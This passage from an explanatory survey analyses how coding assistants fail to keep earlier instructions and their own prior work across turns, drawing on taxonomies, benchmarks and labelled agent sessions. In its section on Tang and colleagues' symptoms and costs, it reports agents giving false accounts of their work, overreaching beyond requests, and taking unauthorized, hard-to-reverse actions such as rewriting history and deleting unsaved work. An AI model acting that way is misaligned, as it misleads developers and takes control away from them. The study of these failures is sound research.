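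A literal rule is easier to apply consistently, but it would exclude the first deletion of the user accounts from the constraint violations, even though that deletion is among the most harmful acts in the published examples. The simplest remedy is to label violations of stated and inferred constraints separately, so that readers can add the two counts together if they wish.

### Failing the current message

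DevBot's reply breaks two of the user's rules. The user repeated the rule about imports in turn 2, the message DevBot was answering, but gave the rule against labeling code blocks only in turn 1. Historical instruction compliance concerns the second kind of failure, where the instruction appears only in an earlier turn, but many published figures combine the two kinds.

*Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by much of the same team, reports figures of this combined kind. It uses the 378 conversations from which the team later derived its taxonomy, taken from public chat logs with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other models of that generation. An LLM judge, DeepSeek-Reasoner, read each full conversation and decided whether each reply fully complied with the user's instructions. By the judge's count, the assistants followed 48.24 percent of instructions,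 and 24.07 percent of conversations contained no failure.

Two experts and two graduate students checked a fifth of the judge's decisions and agreed with more than 85 percent of them, which is a decent rate for this kind of task. But if all the errors were in the same direction, the true share could be almost 15 percentage points higher or lower.

The failure rate depended heavily on what the user wanted:

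| Purpose of the user's message | Messages | Not followed |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning the assistant's reply | 41 | 70.73% |
| Refactoring code (restructuring it without changing what it does) | 100 | 62.00% |
| Fixing bugs | 207 | 61.84% |
| Adding a feature | 58 | 60.34% |
| Reviewing code | 5 | 60.00% |
| Requesting an implementation | 316 | 56.65% |
| Clarifying a requirement | 129 | 50.39% |
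| Asking for information | 342 | 45.61% |
| Polite greeting | 21 | 0.00% |

The failures also cluster in some conversations. Every conversation in the sample has at least two turns, so if each instruction independently had a 48.24 percent chance of success, at most $0.4824^2$, or 23.3 percent, of conversations would be free of failure. The expected share is lower still because some conversations are longer, yet the observed share is slightly above 23.3 percent. Differences between kinds of request probably explain part of this, since a conversation made up of simple questions is more likely to avoid failure than a long attempt to fix a bug.

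In conversations of up to four turns, 38.68 percent of all failures occurred in turn 1, when $C(1)$ is empty, so they cannot involve an earlier instruction. Another 41.22 percent occurred in turn 2, when there was only one earlier message to violate. In longer conversations, the last fifth of the turns contained 27.34 percent of the failures, compared with the 20 percent expected from an even spread. This could be because the assistant loses track of earlier instructions. It could also be because users spend more of their messages on fixing bugs as conversations get longer, and those requests fail more often than average at any point.

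### Forgetting and disregarding

Zhang and colleagues' 2025 paper identifies 46 cases in which the assistant failed to retain an instruction from a previous turn, about 7 percent of the failures in the table above. The failure came an average of 2.65 turns after the instruction, and within four turns in 87 percent of the cases.

The distance runs from the first message of a given type to the first failure on a message of that type, so it doesn't show that an instruction lasts for two or three turns. If a user asks for a bug fix in turn 1 and gets it, then asks for a different fix in turn 4 and doesn't get it, the distance is three turns, even though the assistant hasn't lost track of the first request. The table also averages only about three messages per conversation, so the mean distance could hardly have been large.

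Tang and colleagues attribute 4.30 percent of misalignment episodes to context loss, such as when an agent returns to a visual style the developer had moved away from. They attribute 36.49 percent to a failure to follow a clearly received instruction, and this cause accounts for 73.68 percent of constraint violations. On a quick reading, it seems that agents fail to follow instructions they remember more often than they forget instructions.

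The codebook doesn't support that reading. Annotators assign context loss when the agent's output conflicts with something established earlier, whether the agent "genuinely forgot or chose not to consult" the previous turns, so the label also covers some cases where the agent disregarded them. Annotators use the larger category only when nothing more specific, such as ambiguity, lost context or a habit from training, explains the failure. It records how often transcripts show a broken instruction, but not the reason, and some of those instructions may have had no influence on the agent. Judgments about causes are also not very reliable in general. Two human annotators chose the same cause labels for 65 percent of the episodes in a test sample.

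A transcript alone usually can't show whether an assistant forgot a rule or ignored it, because both lead to the same code. An experimenter can at least ask the model what the rules are. *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) did this with research proposals instead of code. Seven models wrote proposals from briefs with fixed constraints, while a scripted user pressed them for six turns to make the work more novel or more rigorous. After each of the first five turns, Kruthof asked the model to restate the constraints in a separate copy of the conversation. The restatements were 97.3 percent accurate.

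A model could restate the constraints correctly and still write a proposal that didn't fully respect them. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, the share of runs where this happened ranged from 7.9 percent for GPT-5.4 to 93.4 percent for Llama-3.3-70B. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, it ranged from 42.1 to 98.7 percent. Of the runs Claude Opus 4.6 flagged, 91 percent stretched a constraint without plainly breaking it. The brief was still in the conversation when the model restated it, so a correct restatement shows that the model could find the constraints when asked. They may still have had little influence on the proposal while the model was writing it.

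The DevBot conversation follows the same pattern. The assistant confirms the rules in turn 1 and breaks them in turn 2, so the length of the conversation is unlikely to explain the failure.

*ContextCov* (2026), which describes a tool that turns written instructions into automatic checks, distinguishes two ways coding agents fail to follow instructions. In "instruction omission", the agent doesn't attend to the relevant rule while generating code. In "instruction override", it prioritizes the patterns in the surrounding code, or finishing the task quickly, over the rule. A reminder should help with omission but may do little against override.

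The checklist tool in Zhang and colleagues' 2026 paper provides a rough test of whether reminders help models follow earlier instructions. With the checklist, must-do omissions in conversations with a simulated user fell from 58.86 to 45.83 percent for GPT-4o, from 78.65 to 70.58 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 62.38 to 58.30 percent for Qwen2.5-32B. If the models had simply lost track of the constraints, a good checklist should have removed most of the omissions, but more than three quarters remained in each case. Some may remain because the checklist itself missed a constraint, but the result still suggests that losing track of instructions is only part of the problem.

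### Multi-turn tests of coding agents

Benchmarks from 2026 measure compliance over longer coding sessions, using constraints the researchers know in advance. *MTAC-IFBench* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 software projects in which a user gives instructions over seven turns on average. The constraints cover matters such as naming, file locations, comment length, and the order in which the agent plans, edits and tests. Each applies until a later message changes it. Scripts and LLM judges check about 13 constraints per turn, and their verdicts matched those of human assessors on 92 percent of a sample of 400 checks.

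The best of the eleven models, GLM-5.2, met 80.4 percent of the constraints. It met every constraint in only 12.7 percent of turns, and most of the other models did so in fewer than 10 percent. The second figure is much lower than the first mostly because of the number of constraints. A model that met each of 13 constraints independently with a probability of 0.804 would meet all of them only about 6 percent of the time. GLM-5.2 did better because its failures were concentrated in some turns. Any rate of replies with at least one violation depends in the same way on how many rules the user has set.

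Agents could produce working software without following all of their instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 delivered 90.2 percent of the requested functions by the end of the projects but met 78.6 percent of the constraints along the way. Agents rarely put a file in the wrong place or used the wrong text encoding. They did much worse on exact quantities, consistent naming across a project, and procedures with several coordinated steps.

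Compliance also fell as the sessions went on. GLM-5.2 met 85.8 percent of constraints in the first two turns and 76.1 percent in turns 9 and 10, while Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 81.6 to 58.2 percent. Wen and colleagues' conversations get longer, accumulate constraints and produce larger projects all at once, so the decline has several possible causes. Other studies vary these separately, or nearly so:

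- *ComplexIF* (2026), a general benchmark that doesn't focus on code, tested 14 models in conversations of four to ten turns. The models kept track of constraints as the conversation grew, but each additional constraint lowered the share of tasks they completed correctly.
- *SEQUOR* (2026) used open-domain conversations of 50 turns. Even when there was only one constraint to follow, accuracy fell by more than 11 percent between the first turn and the last.
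- *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) tested one deliberately trivial instruction in a context file. Compliance tended to fall as the agent wrote more code within a session, whereas the length of the file, between 25 and 500 lines, made no detectable difference.

Together these results suggest that, over a handful of turns, the number of simultaneous constraints harms compliance more than the number of turns does. In very long sessions, length seems to matter as well. The coding study complicates this because one turn of an agent's work can produce more text than an entire chat, so two agents in their third turn may have produced very different amounts of text since the user's first instruction.

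Wen and colleagues also found that agents followed a constraint less reliably when it replaced an older one than when it was wholly new, probably because the old version was still in the conversation and interfered. This resembles the failure that Zhu observed in the small model. In the Wen study, compliance declined less over the turns for constraints in a project's context file than for those in chat messages, so developers have some reason to put lasting rules in the file.

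Voria and colleagues ran their checking scripts on 6,541 commits that agents had made in 268 real projects, under 621 versions of context files. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but the instructions split sharply into those they followed consistently and those they almost never followed. The split varied with the type of instruction and with the agent. Gradual forgetting doesn't easily explain why agents would never follow an instruction, since they load the file afresh at the start of each session. Voria and colleagues suggest rewording such instructions or enforcing them by some means other than the file.

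## Violations of the assistant's own earlier responses

A reply can conflict with something the assistant wrote earlier, such as a function it defined, a claim it made or a feature it built. Zhang and colleagues sort these conflicts into five subtypes. The most common is partial functionality breakdown, in which a new reply damages code that worked. Its share in the conversations they labeled by hand was 28.63 percent, second only to must-do omission among the nine subtypes.

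### The five subtypes

In a signature mismatch (6.67 percent), the assistant uses a function, class or method from an earlier turn in a way that its definition doesn't allow. A function's signature lists the inputs it takes and the kind of result it returns. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a user was building an event system in C++, a language in which every input has a declared type. In turn 3 the assistant defined a method that takes an elapsed time and an `EventBus`, the object that passes events between parts of the program. In turn 4 the user asked about a syntax error in the line that creates the event system. The assistant diagnosed it correctly, but its sample code handed the method a single collision event instead of the bus:

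```cpp
// Defined in turn 3
void ResolveEvents(std::uint32_t elapsedTime, EventBus &event_bus);

// Called in turn 4, where event is a CollisionEvent
eventSystem.ResolveEvents(100, event);
```

A C++ compiler should reject this call before the program runs. Python doesn't check types in advance, so the same mistake could go unnoticed until the program reached that line.

In a cross-turn inconsistency (7.37 percent), the assistant contradicts its own earlier claim or advice when nothing has changed to justify it. One user pasted a Python class, and the assistant explained what each part did, including two methods named `_get_steps_to_build_model` and `_build_model_script`. When the user then asked whether the code had any problems, the assistant contradicted its own explanation by objecting that the same two methods were "not defined in the code".

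For partial functionality breakdown, the published example is the email script that lost its HTML formatting when the user asked for a proxy tunnel. Reduced to the lines that matter, the two versions look roughly like this:

```python
# Turn 1: builds an HTML message
message = MIMEMultipart()
message.attach(MIMEText(body, "html"))

# Turn 2: tries to fix the proxy and rebuilds the message
smtp_connection.sock = proxy
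message = MIMEText(body)
```

Without the "html" argument, `MIMEText` produces plain text. The user complained only about the connection, so the assistant had no reason to change the message. The line that assigns the proxy is also wrong.

In a code rollback (1.10 percent), an error returns after the assistant has fixed it. For example, a user asked for a chessboard drawn in text characters after White opened by moving a pawn from square e2 to e4. The first drawing still had the pawn on e2. When the user complained, the assistant cleared e2 but left e4 empty. The user pointed out that e4 should hold a pawn, but the third drawing had the pawn back on e2 and e4 still empty, as in the first.

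A repetitive response (11.06 percent) repeats the previous answer even though the user has said something new. One user asked "What is my input NAME_1 length here?" and received the previous reply word for word, including the code samples.

### Telling the five apart

Annotators can usually find the right label by asking what the earlier turns had established and what the new reply does to it.

| Established earlier | What the new reply does | Subtype |
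|---|---|---|
| A contract for using a piece of code | Uses the code in some other way | Signature mismatch |
| An assertion | Contradicts it without new information | Cross-turn inconsistency |
| A working feature | Breaks or removes it | Partial functionality breakdown |
| A repaired defect | Brings the defect back | Code rollback |
| Any previous answer | Repeats it despite a new message | Repetitive response |

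The labels need different amounts of evidence. An annotator can identify a signature mismatch by comparing two pieces of code. For a breakdown, the annotator must also judge that the earlier code worked, which may mean running it. A rollback requires three versions: one with the defect, one without it and one with it again, so it cannot happen in a conversation of two turns. The labeled conversations average only about three user messages, which probably explains part of the low share.

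Some cases are borderline. For example, the assistant may add a required input to a function without updating the older calls to it. The programmer sees the kind of error that a signature mismatch produces, but the old calls were correct until the definition changed. This counts as a breakdown in the table because code that worked has stopped working.

The two Adas in the pandas example could be labeled a breakdown or a rollback, depending on the programmer's second message, even though the code is the same. The rewrite brought back a repaired defect if that message was a bug report, but broke a working feature if it was a feature request. Almost every rollback is also a breakdown, because bringing back a repaired defect breaks something that worked. A codebook should therefore tell annotators whether to prefer the narrower label or apply both.

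### When the lost feature was also an instruction

The user's first message in the email case asked for an HTML email, and nothing later withdrew that. The plain-text version therefore fits the previous category too, as a must-do omission. Whether the user asked for the feature and whether it ever worked are separate questions, and together they give four cases:

| | It worked after an earlier reply | It never worked |
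|---|---|---|
| The user had asked for it | Breakdown and must-do omission | Must-do omission |
| The user had not asked for it | Breakdown | Neither |

The HTML formatting belongs in the top left cell. The proxy belongs in the top right because the user asked for it in turn 1 and never got it. The user also repeated the request in turn 2, so the reply doesn't do what the current message asks either. If the user had asked only for "an email" and the assistant had chosen HTML on its own, losing the formatting would have been only a breakdown.

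The two categories therefore measure different things, but few turns seem to have received both labels. The nine published shares add up to 104.63 percent, so if they are shares of the turns that received any label, at most about 5 percent of those turns received more than one. Users ask for most of the features that end up in their programs, so many turns would presumably qualify for both labels. On that reading of the shares, the annotators must have chosen a single label in most cases like the email script, although multi-label coding allowed both. How the total divides between must-do omissions and breakdowns would then depend partly on how they chose.

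### Whether earlier output deserves protection

All five labels require the assistant to respect its earlier replies, but those replies may have been wrong. The definition of cross-turn inconsistency exempts a contradiction that follows a "valid context update", such as an edit to the code by the user, but not one that arises when the assistant corrects its own mistake unprompted. If the assistant had first overlooked the two methods in the Python class and then described them correctly, with no new information in between, its replies would contradict each other just as much, but the second would be the useful one.

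Annotators could avoid counting corrections as violations by checking which statement is true. This is easy in the published example, because they could read the class and see that the first description was right. Advice is harder to judge, since two libraries may both be reasonable choices. Even a correct reversal can cause problems if the assistant doesn't acknowledge it, because the user then has two incompatible answers and no indication of which to trust.

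When the earlier response is code, an annotator also has to decide whether the user accepted it. Zhang and colleagues judge from the structure of the first email script that it would have produced HTML, but they don't report that the user ever received such an email. A user who moves on to another problem may be satisfied with the code or may not have checked it.

Users sometimes want earlier behavior replaced, so *EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests agents only on requirements that are still active. Its 26 tasks run for 5 to 15 rounds, and later messages may correct or contradict earlier ones. It distinguishes regressions, where the agent breaks something that should still work, from "stale superseded behavior", where the agent keeps something the user has replaced. In the early rounds, agents passed 43.2 percent of the rounds that only added something, 31.9 percent of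 those that corrected earlier behavior and 25.0 percent of those that conflicted with it.

An agent can also wrongly conclude that it doesn't need to preserve its earlier work. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) describes a case in which GPT-5.6 had added decorators, Python code that wraps a function to change its behavior, to a project. The agent was later asked for decorators that could be stacked. It no longer had the earlier conversation, so it searched the project's history for existing behavior it should preserve. It found that the decorators were "only just added in the latest commit", decided that there was "no earlier decorator contract to preserve" and redesigned them. Two tests from the earlier request then failed.

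Checking the history was sensible, but a feature's age is weak evidence of whether anyone needs it. Somebody had asked for those decorators, which seems a better reason to protect them than their age. By the same reasoning, a choice that nobody requested or relied on, such as an internal variable's name, doesn't deserve protection.

Repetition differs from the other labels in this group because a word-for-word repeat is consistent with the assistant's earlier reply. It fails to address the user's new message, a kind of failure that the scheme otherwise leaves out. Zhang and colleagues' experts initially called it "Non-Progressive Response", which describes the problem better. The label belongs here only in the sense that annotators have to compare two of the assistant's replies to spot it. Moving it elsewhere would reduce the group's combined share by about a fifth.

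The evidence for rollback as a separate subtype is also thin because its only published example is a drawing of a chessboard, so there is no program to run. The supposed repair in turn 2 left White missing a pawn, so the assistant arguably replaced one wrong board with another without resolving anything. A crash on empty lines that the assistant fixes in turn 2 and reintroduces in turn 5 would be a much clearer case.

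### Regression when code changes over several turns

In software engineering, a regression is the loss of behavior that used to work. Real conversations rarely include tests that would reveal one, so *Developer-LLM Conversations* (Zhong, Zou and Adams, 2025) used static analysis, which inspects code without running it. The study followed each coding task from turn to turn in CodeChat, a collection of 82,845 conversations that users had with ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. In Python, the share of tasks whose code used an undefined variable rose from 23.5 percent in turn 1 to 32.8 percent in turn 5. But import errors in Python fell from 48.3 to 44.6 percent, and missing comments in Java fell from 78.1 to 63.4 percent. The most frequent problems in JavaScript, C++ and C# showed no significant trend.

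The rise in undefined variables may mean that code gets worse as it is revised, but there are at least two other possible explanations. The figure for turn 5 covers only the tasks that lasted that long, about 35 percent of the Python tasks, and they may have lasted because the code had problems. An assistant may also answer a follow-up with only the changed lines, in which case the analysis would report a variable as undefined even though an earlier reply had defined it. Some users in the collection asked for the complete program instead of partial fixes, which suggests that such fragments were fairly common.

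Rawal, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation*, avoided both problems by fixing the task in advance. Their benchmark, MT-Sec, spreads a programming task over three messages and then runs the same tests as for the original one-message version. The tests check that the program works and that it resists a known type of attack. In expansion tasks the user adds functions step by step, in editing tasks the user revises earlier requests, and in refactoring tasks the user asks for cleaner code that does the same thing. The percentages of programs that were both correct and secure include these:

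| Model | One message | Expansion | Editing | Refactoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 51.9 | 30.8 | 41.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 | 51.4 | 34.9 | 40.0 | 44.3 |

Length alone doesn't explain the losses. When two unrelated tasks preceded the real one, o4-mini scored 58 percent, about the same as its 56.8 percent without them, but it scored 38.7 percent on the expansion version of the tasks.

Because MT-Sec tests only the final program, the code that fails may never have worked. The refactoring tasks come closest to testing for regression, since the first message already specifies the function and the later ones ask only for restructuring. The two models lost only 4 and 7 points on these tasks. More direct evidence of regression comes from another experiment by the same team, in which every message included a written security policy. Some models got the security code right at first, then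 reworked it after reading the policy again and introduced new errors. In the expansion tasks, o4-mini scored 32.3 percent with the policy in every message and 35.5 percent with the policy only in the last one.

In Ma and colleagues' eight-turn conversations, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 failed at least one of the original tests by turn 8 on between 46 and 48 percent of the tasks they had solved perfectly in turn 1. Four of the researchers labeled the root cause of 384 failures from all six models. New code conflicted with earlier requirements in 55.7 percent of these failures, while the model had lost track of the context in only 21.1 percent.

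The most common cause, at 28.6 percent, was "over-guarding", where new checks reject input that the program used to accept. For example, a user might ask for a function that adds up orders to reject invalid ones, and the assistant might make it reject free samples because their price is zero. The assistant has added a rule without working out how it affects previously valid inputs, rather than forgotten the old function. Five of the six models had their largest loss in turn 2 or 3, when the requests were for input checks and support for more input formats, so the damage did not require a long conversation.

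Much newer agents also break their own work. Cuadron and Gupta gave ten agents chains of 20 requests based on the histories of 140 Python projects. Each request opened a fresh conversation, so the agent saw the code it had written but none of the earlier messages. The agents broke a previously passing test in 23 to 43 percent of attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate. In 1,111 of the 1,251 regressions in which an older test failed, the test belonged to an earlier request in the same chain, so the agents had mostly damaged behavior they had built themselves.

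The risk at each request was modest, but it compounds over a chain of requests, as it does over several constraints. If an agent that hasn't yet failed has a 5 percent chance of failing at each new request, either by getting the new task wrong or by breaking something older, only about 36 percent of chains get through 20 requests without a failure. Estimates made this way were within 3 percentage points of the observed share of failure-free chains for every agent.

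An agent can also fail an old test because it never got the feature right, however, and that is not a regression. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had agents build programs in several steps and tested the old requirements along with the new ones. GPT 5.5 passed all the new tests at 28.1 percent of the steps, but passed both the new and old tests at only 14.8 percent. The gap includes features that the agent had never got right, which belong in the top right cell of the email table.

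A more capable model does not necessarily break fewer existing tests. In *TensorBench* (2026), which tests agents on changes to a framework for numerical computing, the share of changes that broke existing tests fell from 27.1 percent for Claude 4.6 to 16.1 percent for Claude 4.7. Each version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, solved more tasks than the one before, but the share rose from 28.1 percent in version 5.3 to 36.7 percent in version 5.4 before falling to 23.6 percent in version 5.5.

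### Prompts and checks that repair the damage

Zhong and colleagues also examined what users write just before an error goes away, using a sample of 267 cases in which one reply contained a syntax error and the next did not. The user had pointed out the mistake and asked for a fix in 22.8 percent of cases, asked a guiding question in 16.9 percent, and added specific instructions in 16.5 percent. Zhong and colleagues call the first approach the most effective, but the sample contains only successes. Pointing out a mistake may account for the largest share simply because users do it most often. Judging its effectiveness would require knowing how often such messages fail.

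Cuadron and Gupta provide better evidence for the same advice, because they compared what happened with and without feedback. Agents repaired 8 to 30 percent of newly failing tests by the next request without feedback, and 28 to 60 percent after a single message that verification had failed. For the two agents that received repeated rejections, naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three rounds of rejection without details. But the extra repair work also raised the share of attempts with a regression by 3 to 9 percentage points. Similarly, when the email user asked the assistant to fix the proxy, the formatting was lost.

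Ma and colleagues limited this kind of loss with a "verification gate" that automatically reruns the old tests after every reply. If fewer tests pass than before, the program gives the model the last good version and one more attempt at the request. The average share of original tests passed in turn 8 rose from 75.8 to 87.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3 and from 31.6 to 47.3 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. The gate uses the same tests that produce the final score, so a programmer with incomplete tests should expect a smaller gain. Still, of the remedies tried, including reminders of earlier requirements, only the gate consistently helped all six models. Zhang and colleagues' checklist, which also relies on reminders, reduced breakdowns only from 34.78 to 29.38 percent for GPT-4o.

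Zhang and colleagues also recommend telling the assistant which parts of the code it may change each turn. Limiting it to the connection code would have preserved the HTML email. Smaller edits aren't always safer, though. When Rawal and colleagues had models return only their changes instead of the whole program, GPT-4o's score on editing tasks fell from 40.1 to 29.1 percent, and the other five models also did worse. That experiment restricted the format of the reply, not which code the model could change, and some of the drop may come from changes that didn't fit the existing file.

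## Separating what went wrong from why, at what cost and how it was repaired

The list of nine interaction smells mixes causes with results. "Incomplete instruction" is a reason a reply might go wrong, whereas "partial functionality breakdown" is a result. The list has no entry for how the result harmed the user or how anyone fixed it.

Suppose the programmer with the order file asks the assistant to "handle refunds" but doesn't say how the file marks them. The assistant guesses that every order with a note attached is a refund, so customers who left delivery instructions now get the wrong totals. The request was incomplete, and the reply broke a working feature. Multi-label coding lets annotators record both facts, but the labels don't show that one led to the other. If annotators record only one, they have to choose between the cause and the effect.

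In the conversations Zhang and colleagues studied, partial functionality breakdown was about six and a half times as common as incomplete instructions. But missing information may have caused some of the broken features, so the totals may understate its importance. The remedies also differ, since a clarifying question might have prevented the bad guess about refunds, while rerunning old tests would only have revealed the damage.

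Some definitions include a theory of the cause. Zhang and colleagues define code rollback as the model neglecting an earlier fix and in effect using an older version of the code. An annotator can see that an old error is back, but the transcript doesn't show how the model produced it.

### Seven symptoms

Tang and colleagues describe each misalignment episode on four separate axes: symptom (what the agent did wrong), cause (why), outcome (what harm it caused) and resolution (whether anyone fixed it, and who). Their 20,574 sessions come from 1,639 repositories, where projects keep their code and its history. About 72 percent are chat histories that developers exported with a tool called SpecStory, and the rest come from Baumann and colleagues' SWE-chat. GPT-5.4 labeled the 16,118 episodes that remained after poorly supported cases were filtered out.

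| Symptom | What the agent does | All | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer constraint violation | Breaks an instruction the developer stated | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Misread developer intent | Acts on a wrong interpretation of the request | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% |
| Inaccurate self-reporting | Gives a false account of its own work, such as claiming a success that didn't happen | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% |
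| Faulty implementation | Attempts the right task but writes incorrect code | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% |
| Wrong project diagnosis | Misunderstands the code, the system or the source of a problem | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% |
| Self-initiated overreach | Does something beyond the request, and the developer objects | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% |
| Operational execution error | Issues a malformed command or misuses a tool | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% |

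The shares add up to more than 100 percent because about 30 percent of episodes have more than one symptom. Another 0.34 percent fit none of the seven symptoms.

The classification doesn't fully separate symptoms from causes. The symptoms "misread developer intent" and "wrong project diagnosis" describe what the agent seems to have believed, which partly explains what went wrong. In one published episode, a developer asked for more thorough tests. The agent wrote a test that expected a date function to return 1961, but the function returned 1936, so the test failed. The episode's labels are "faulty implementation" for the symptom and acting too soon for the cause. But according to the published description, the failure also came from misunderstanding the function, and the codebook's definition of a wrong diagnosis includes misunderstanding what existing code does. Another annotator could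 reasonably have chosen "wrong project diagnosis" as the symptom instead.

### Causes, including unknown ones

| Cause | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following failure | The agent didn't follow a clear instruction, and nothing more specific explains why | 36.49% |
| Cannot determine | The conversation doesn't reveal the cause | 26.85% |
| Underspecified instruction | The request left room for interpretation, and the agent filled it wrongly | 15.36% |
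| Premature action | The agent acted before checking the current state of the project | 11.11% |
| Scope overreach | The agent knew what the developer wanted but chose to do more | 9.47% |
| Context loss | The agent's work conflicts with something settled earlier in the conversation | 4.30% |
| Default-driven override | The agent's usual habits prevailed over a stated preference | 2.44% |

The "cannot determine" category is useful because it lets annotators avoid guessing which of the other six causes applies. An error message shows that code failed, for example, but the transcript may not show which files the agent had read or what it had tested. "Cannot determine" accounts for 49.50 percent of the causes assigned to faulty implementations and 48.17 percent of those assigned to inaccurate self-reports.

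Some of the other causes explain little because they mostly restate the symptom. Scope overreach is the cause of 66.99 percent of overreach episodes, which means only that agents do too much because they choose to. The same is true of instruction-following failure when it is given as the reason an agent broke an instruction. The four remaining causes (underspecified instructions, premature action, context loss and default-driven override) add up to 33 percent, so at most a third of the episodes have a cause that adds much to the symptom.

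Knowing the cause of a breakdown can suggest a remedy. Premature action accounts for 41.01 percent of wrong project diagnoses. In those cases, the agent might have avoided the mistake by inspecting the relevant files or settings before settling on an explanation.

### One episode on all four axes

A developer asked an agent, in Japanese, to deploy the latest code to production, which means making it live for users. The agent began with this line:

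```bash
cd ai-chat-app-new && git status
```

The `&&` operator joins two commands and runs the second only if the first succeeds. The computer was using a version of PowerShell, a Windows command program, that doesn't accept `&&`. The developer reported the error, and the agent replied that it would run the commands separately.

Tang and colleagues classify the symptom as an operational execution error, since the agent was pursuing the right goal with a command that couldn't run. The outcome is classified as lost effort or trust only, because the command failed before it changed anything. On the resolution axis, the episode counts as fixed by the agent after pushback. The quoted evidence ends with the agent's promise to run the commands separately, so this label assumes the agent kept that promise.

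The published cause is default-driven override, but the case doesn't meet that label's definition, which requires a conflict with a preference the developer had stated. The developer had said only what to deploy. Premature action fits better, because the agent didn't check which command program it was using. One advantage of separate axes is that this labeling mistake doesn't affect the other three labels, so a reader who distrusts the causes can still use the symptoms and costs.

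This episode would receive no label in Zhang and colleagues' scheme, because the request was clear enough and the faulty command came in the first turn.

### What the episodes cost

In 90.50 percent of episodes, the misalignment only wasted the developer's effort or reduced their trust. Another 8.44 percent involved damage that was easy to reverse, and 0.07 percent, or 11 episodes, involved damage that was hard to reverse. In most of those 11, an agent acted without the developer's authorization. One agent finalized a release without confirmation, and another rewrote a project's history and deleted work the developer hadn't yet saved to it.

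The boundary between effort and easily reversed damage is less clear than these figures make it appear. Under the codebook, an episode belongs in the effort-only category if the agent's mistake never reached the project. By that rule, the infinite scroll in the pagination episode should count as reversible damage, because the agent had put it into the code, but the published label is effort only. The episode in which the agent changed the shape of the slides also involved a small, reversible edit, and it is labeled as damage.

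The same doubt applies to many other cases. Only 25 percent of faulty implementations count as damage, although an agent that writes incorrect code into a project has usually changed the project. When Tang and colleagues reran the analysis with Claude Opus 4.8 on 500 sessions, the two models' labels differed mainly on what counted as damage and whether a resolution was visible. Hard-to-reverse damage stayed below 2 percent with both models. The evidence that lasting damage is rare in these logs is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the exact figure of 90.50 percent.

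Low damage also doesn't mean the agents would have been safe unsupervised. The developers in these sessions were watching closely enough to object, and Tang and colleagues argue that the developers' effort kept mistakes from spreading. An agent that works unattended for hours wouldn't have that protection.

### Who repaired them

A resolution was visible in 1,504 episodes, or 9.33 percent. The outcome of the other 90.67 percent is unknown, because developers tend to report failures but move on without comment once something works.

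Of the 1,504 visible repairs, the agent made 91.49 percent after the developer pointed out the problem. The developer took over in 5.52 percent, and the agent corrected itself without pushback in 2.99 percent. These figures are a poor measure of how often agents catch their own mistakes, because the method almost guarantees a high share of repairs after pushback. If an agent notices a broken test and fixes it before replying, the developer has no reason to complain, so the case never enters the data.

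The differences between symptoms are more informative. Agents corrected themselves in 20.21 percent of the visibly resolved execution errors, presumably because a failed command produces an immediate error message. (This can't be a percentage of all execution errors, because a fifth of those would be more than the 45 self-corrections in the whole data set.) Developers were most likely to take over when the agent had overreached, doing so in 13.33 percent of the resolved cases. Tang and colleagues suggest this is because clicking "undo" is easier than describing which changes to remove.

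Problems also carried over from one session to the next. After a session with at least one misalignment, the next session in the same repository had one 51.9 percent of the time, compared with 33.6 percent after a session without any. The difference may arise because some repositories have harder tasks or developers who complain more. But among consecutive sessions that both had misalignments, execution errors followed execution errors about four times as often as their overall frequency would predict. A lasting feature of the computer, such as a version of PowerShell that rejects `&&`, could explain this.

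### Editors, command lines and change over time

The larger share of constraint violations in command-line sessions doesn't necessarily mean that agents there are worse at following instructions, because those sessions had only 5.1 misalignments per 100 user turns, compared with 13.2 in editors. Multiplying each rate by the share of constraint violations gives about 2.5 violations per 100 turns at the command line and 4.3 in editors. This comparison is rough, since developers often delegate larger jobs at the command line and one turn can cover much more work.

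When damage occurred, it spread further in command-line sessions than in editors. It affected other parts of the project in 31.03 percent of damaging command-line episodes, compared with 12.70 percent in editors, and systems outside the project in 7.82 percent, compared with 1.60 percent. Command-line agents more often deploy software, manage a project's history and call outside services, so their mistakes can affect more of the project and more outside systems.

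Tang and colleagues warn against treating any of these contrasts as an effect of the interface. The two groups used different agents for different tasks, and many of the command-line sessions came from a separate collection. Within the SpecStory exports alone, the differences are in the same direction but smaller. There, constraint violations account for 44.75 percent of command-line misalignments, and faulty implementations for 11.65 percent.

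Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of misalignments fell by about 0.8 per 100 user turns each month, while constraint violations and inaccurate self-reports grew as a share of the total. Both may still have become less frequent. For example, if constraint violations fell from 4 to 3 per 100 turns while all other misalignments fell from 8 to 3, the share of constraint violations would rise from a third to a half.

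Better models may explain some of the decline, but the mix of sessions also changed. Command-line sessions are concentrated late in the period and have fewer misalignments per turn, so their growth alone would lower the overall rate. Tang and colleagues analyzed the two groups separately to check whether this shift also explained the changing shares. The share of constraint violations grew significantly in both groups. The share of inaccurate self-reports also rose in both, but neither increase was statistically significant, so the evidence for that trend is much weaker.

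Tang and colleagues acknowledge other limits in the data. Developers who log their sessions publicly are probably early adopters, and private company projects are largely missing. Developers are also more likely to complain in writing about some failures than others, so small coding errors that they quietly fix by hand may look rarer than they are.

### Fitting the nine interaction smells into the scheme

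The following table matches the two schemes by their written definitions. It doesn't come from labeling the same transcripts both ways.

| Interaction smell | Closest labels on the four axes |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous instruction | Cause: underspecified instruction |
| Incomplete instruction | Cause: underspecified instruction |
| Must-do omission | Symptom: developer constraint violation |
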